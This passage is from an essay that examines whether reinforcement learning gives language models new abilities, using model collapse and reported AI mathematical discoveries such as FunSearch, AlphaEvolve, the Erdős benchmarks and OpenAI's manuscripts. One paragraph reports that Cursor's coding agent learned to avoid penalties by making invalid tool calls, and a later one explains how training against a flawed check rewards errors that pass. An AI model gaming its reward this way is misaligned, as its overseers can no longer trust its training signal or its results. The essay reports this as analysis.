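The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The model may therefore have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to programmers, but it is little evidence that the model can write code it couldn't write before.

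Cursor later applied the same approach to its coding agent, with a new version about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports that the agent learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures.

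### Forgetting, collapse and the value of a check

Continual updates can also weaken skills a model already has. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model trained only on chat fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH500. Another copy reached 58.7% after training on mathematics, then fell to 33.3% after training on chat. A copy trained on both at once scored 57.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that online RL often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Even so, a model can lose a skill that is missing from its current training data.

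A different danger arises when models train on generated text without any selection. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually degenerated. Rare content can disappear because a finite sample may miss it. For example, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing an output whose probability is 0.001. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in that sample would then give the missing output a probability of zero, and no later model trained this way could recover it.

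*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 ($\pi^2/6$) times its original size. Keeping the original data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models.

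RL differs from both cases because a score decides which outputs the model learns from. Suppose that a check accepts correct outputs with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and that the next model reproduces the accepted outputs exactly. If $s$ is the share of correct outputs, the odds change to

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $s = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the share of correct outputs rises to 43% after one round and 69% after two. Even a poor check can therefore help, as long as it accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. A majority vote meets this condition only on questions where the right answer is already the most common.

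The second round helps only if the check makes different mistakes each time. If it always accepts the same wrong outputs, the first round removes all the other wrong ones, and the share of correct outputs stays near 43% however long training continues. A model trained against such a check gets better at producing the errors that pass, as Cursor's agent did. Lean and the rules of Go don't have this weakness, but Lean can only check a proof of the statement it is given, and the rules of Go apply only to games of Go.

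## Reported discoveries and what they can prove

AI companies present new theorems and scientific findings as evidence that their models go beyond what people know. A result is new to the world (sense 5) only if it is correct and nobody had found it before. It is evidence about reinforcement learning (RL) only if it also depends on changes that RL made to the weights, which is much harder to establish.

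### New results from frozen models

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, produced a new mathematical result with a language model whose weights never changed during the search. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The system stores short programs with their scores, puts some of the better ones into a prompt, and asks the model for an improved version. It then runs the new program, scores the output, and stores the program if it ran correctly. Later prompts use these stored programs, so the model starts from better and better ones.

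One task was the cap set problem in eight dimensions, which uses the 6,561 points whose eight coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The aim is to choose as many points as possible without including a whole line. The model wrote functions that gave each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the best earlier set had 496. Anyone can check that the set contains no line, because two points determine the third on their line and the set has only 130,816 pairs.

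AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses the same loop but can edit whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard school method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can verify the result by multiplying out the formulas.

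Whether 48 is a record depends on the exact problem, though. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a method based on the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

With this identity, each of the 16 entries of the product needs two multiplications. The leftover terms need two more for each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, so the total is also 48. But the identity only holds if the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so it fails when the entries are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's method still works in that case, so a programmer can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices. The result is therefore new only for the stricter problem, where the method must work even if the order of multiplication matters.

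Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. These results show that a discovery doesn't require weight updates during the search. However, Google had already trained Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, partly with RL, and that training may have contributed.

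### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). But GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, hadn't known about these papers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

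GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, but its answers weren't new in sense 5. They were easy to mistake for new results because "open" on such a website only means that the curator doesn't know of a solution. A test of n-gram novelty wouldn't have caught the error, since a model can reword a known proof, so someone who knows the field has to search the literature for the argument itself.

### Sixty-eight open problems

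Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later worked with Bloom on a more careful test. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose only conjectures that seemed the hardest and most interesting and whose solution would earn a person a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians have worked on most of them for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than for an obscure problem.

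Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that the proof was valid and matched the original statement. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, numbers 74 and 126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

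Adamczewski and Bloom also report further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. The table includes all attempts.

| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of $n$ positive whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of $2^n$? | No | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours, however close to two-colourable its finite parts must be? | No | 6 of 6 |
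| 126 | Must the number of primes that divide sums of two members of a set of $n$ numbers grow faster than $\log n$? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Does a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contain every tree with $k$ points? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Is every fraction from 1 up to 2 the growth exponent for the largest graphs that avoid some bipartite graph? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sums of two distinct members of a set of $n$ positive integers. For the set 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, whose prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Astra's best proof improves this to $\sqrt{n}$. Its four successful attempts contained three apparently distinct arguments, two of which gave weaker bounds. This variety is hard to explain as the recall of a single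 memorised proof.

Problem 548 dates from 1962, but Astra's proof of it is short. Suppose the graph has $n$ points and $m$ edges. List all the points in some order, then pick a later point that shares an edge with the first one. There are $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this. If the graph doesn't contain the tree, an inductive argument shows that there are at most $(k-2)\,n!$ ways. It follows that

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

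A graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree. Mathematicians had missed this argument for over sixty years, but it needs no new body of concepts. Byrnes doubts that frozen models can build whole new fields, and a proof like this doesn't resolve that doubt.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, gives June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested, before anyone solved these problems. The complete proofs are therefore very probably absent from the training data (sense 1) as well as new to the world. Problems 74 and 126 are clearly within Astra's effective support (sense 4), since it solved them on every attempt. The benchmark doesn't show whether they were already within the effective support of Astra's base model.

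Astra solved none of the other 63 problems. It completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 of these, 172 in all. With so few attempts, a model can easily fail at a problem it is able to solve. A model may also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem, whose written proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

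Another project, First Proof, tests models on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published. The model can't have read the solutions, but the mathematicians already know them, so a correct answer is evidence of novelty in sense 1 only. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the organisers ran four AI systems on ten such problems. For seven of the problems, at least one referee gave a solution a passing grade.

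### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because one group can include several solved problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results.

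OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be higher, because mathematicians have had little time to check the rest.

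Many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions. International Business Times reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release haven't endorsed the findings. It also says OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

The results on Bloom's 68 problems are easier to assess, because he chose the problems and fixed their exact statements before the release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, and Epoch AI credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's release. These are strong candidates for novelty in sense 5. The total of 17 can't be compared with the two Astra solved in the benchmark run, because it counts solutions by anyone on any budget.

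### Proofs that few people can follow

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It said that about 10,000 agents running an internal model had found a case in which a fluid starts at rest and reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The proof uses an outside force on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, allows such a force.

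A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the written proof OpenAI released doesn't match the Lean version, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem but the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A valid Lean proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct.

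The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". But the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so the result had no official recognition by late November 2026. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a paper that claims the same kind of breakdown without any outside force. They hadn't yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

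On the same day, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he worked on with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement and the proof are correct. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematics library, then ran several independent proof checkers.

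However, no person has read the whole argument. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone has to understand it and compare it with earlier work to decide which of its ideas are new. It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more at earlier stages.

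### New theorems from known ideas

A theorem can be new even when its proof uses existing ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by Astra. One answers an old question about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. It shows that at least one group isn't "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate it in a particular way. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

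Another of the ten results concerns how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's manuscript didn't credit them. Both theorems appear to be new in sense 5, so the missing credit doesn't mean the model merely retrieved them. But they are better evidence of composing existing skills than of inventing new primitive ones.

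OpenAI's later results also build on earlier methods. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Scientific American. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem, and five outside physicists later said they were satisfied with the proof. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks the other half has no such earlier work to build on and is still far off.

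Unpublished work is harder to trace. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had used drafts that he and Alpöge kept in its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI replied that his prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data and the records of the run. If the drafts were in the training data, parts of the proof might not be new even in sense 1.

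Unpublished work can also reach a model through its input. Suppose biologists give a model their unpublished findings about an enzyme, and the model explains how the enzyme works. It could have repeated or extended their findings without any relevant knowledge in its weights. To judge what the model added, outsiders would need to compare its answer with everything the biologists gave it.

### What reinforcement learning contributed

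A new theorem proved by a frontier model can't show what RL contributed, because the model differs from its predecessors in many other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. OpenAI researchers discussed an earlier mathematics model in a 2025 interview with Scientific American. They described its RL training, but also said that letting it think for hours had brought surprising gains. RL may have taught the model to use those hours well, but a longer time limit helps even without any change to the weights.

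Comparing finished models doesn't separate these causes either. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, while the other four models each failed their only attempt. That difference is too large to be luck, but the models may differ in size, pretraining data and RL. OpenAI's choice of problems may also explain some of Astra's advantage. According to a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since also proved that non-sofic groups exist. But whoever prompted them already knew a proof was possible, and the models may have had access to Astra's proof.

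Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many. Without that number, nobody can tell whether Astra solves such problems reliably or only occasionally, and the base model may also be able to solve them occasionally.

A direct test would run the same model before and after RL on the same open problems, with the same tools and budget. Problem 126 would be a good candidate, because Astra solved it in all four attempts. If the version from before RL failed 300 times, we could be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. At $300 per attempt, those 300 attempts would cost $90,000, less than half of the $220,000 that Epoch AI's attempts with Astra cost in total. Only OpenAI could run the test, because it hasn't released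 the earlier version.

Even OpenAI would find it difficult to compare the base model fairly with the RL-trained one. A model straight from pretraining can rarely work with tools for hours or write its answer in the required form, so it might fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning could teach it to do both, but the examples would have to leave out any useful mathematics. Models trained with RL also learn unintended ways to score well, and the same comparison could show whether the base model already produced them.

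TTT-Discover came closer to such a test by comparing frozen and updated copies of one model on the same problem. But OpenAI had already used RL to train that model, so the experiment measures only what further updates added.
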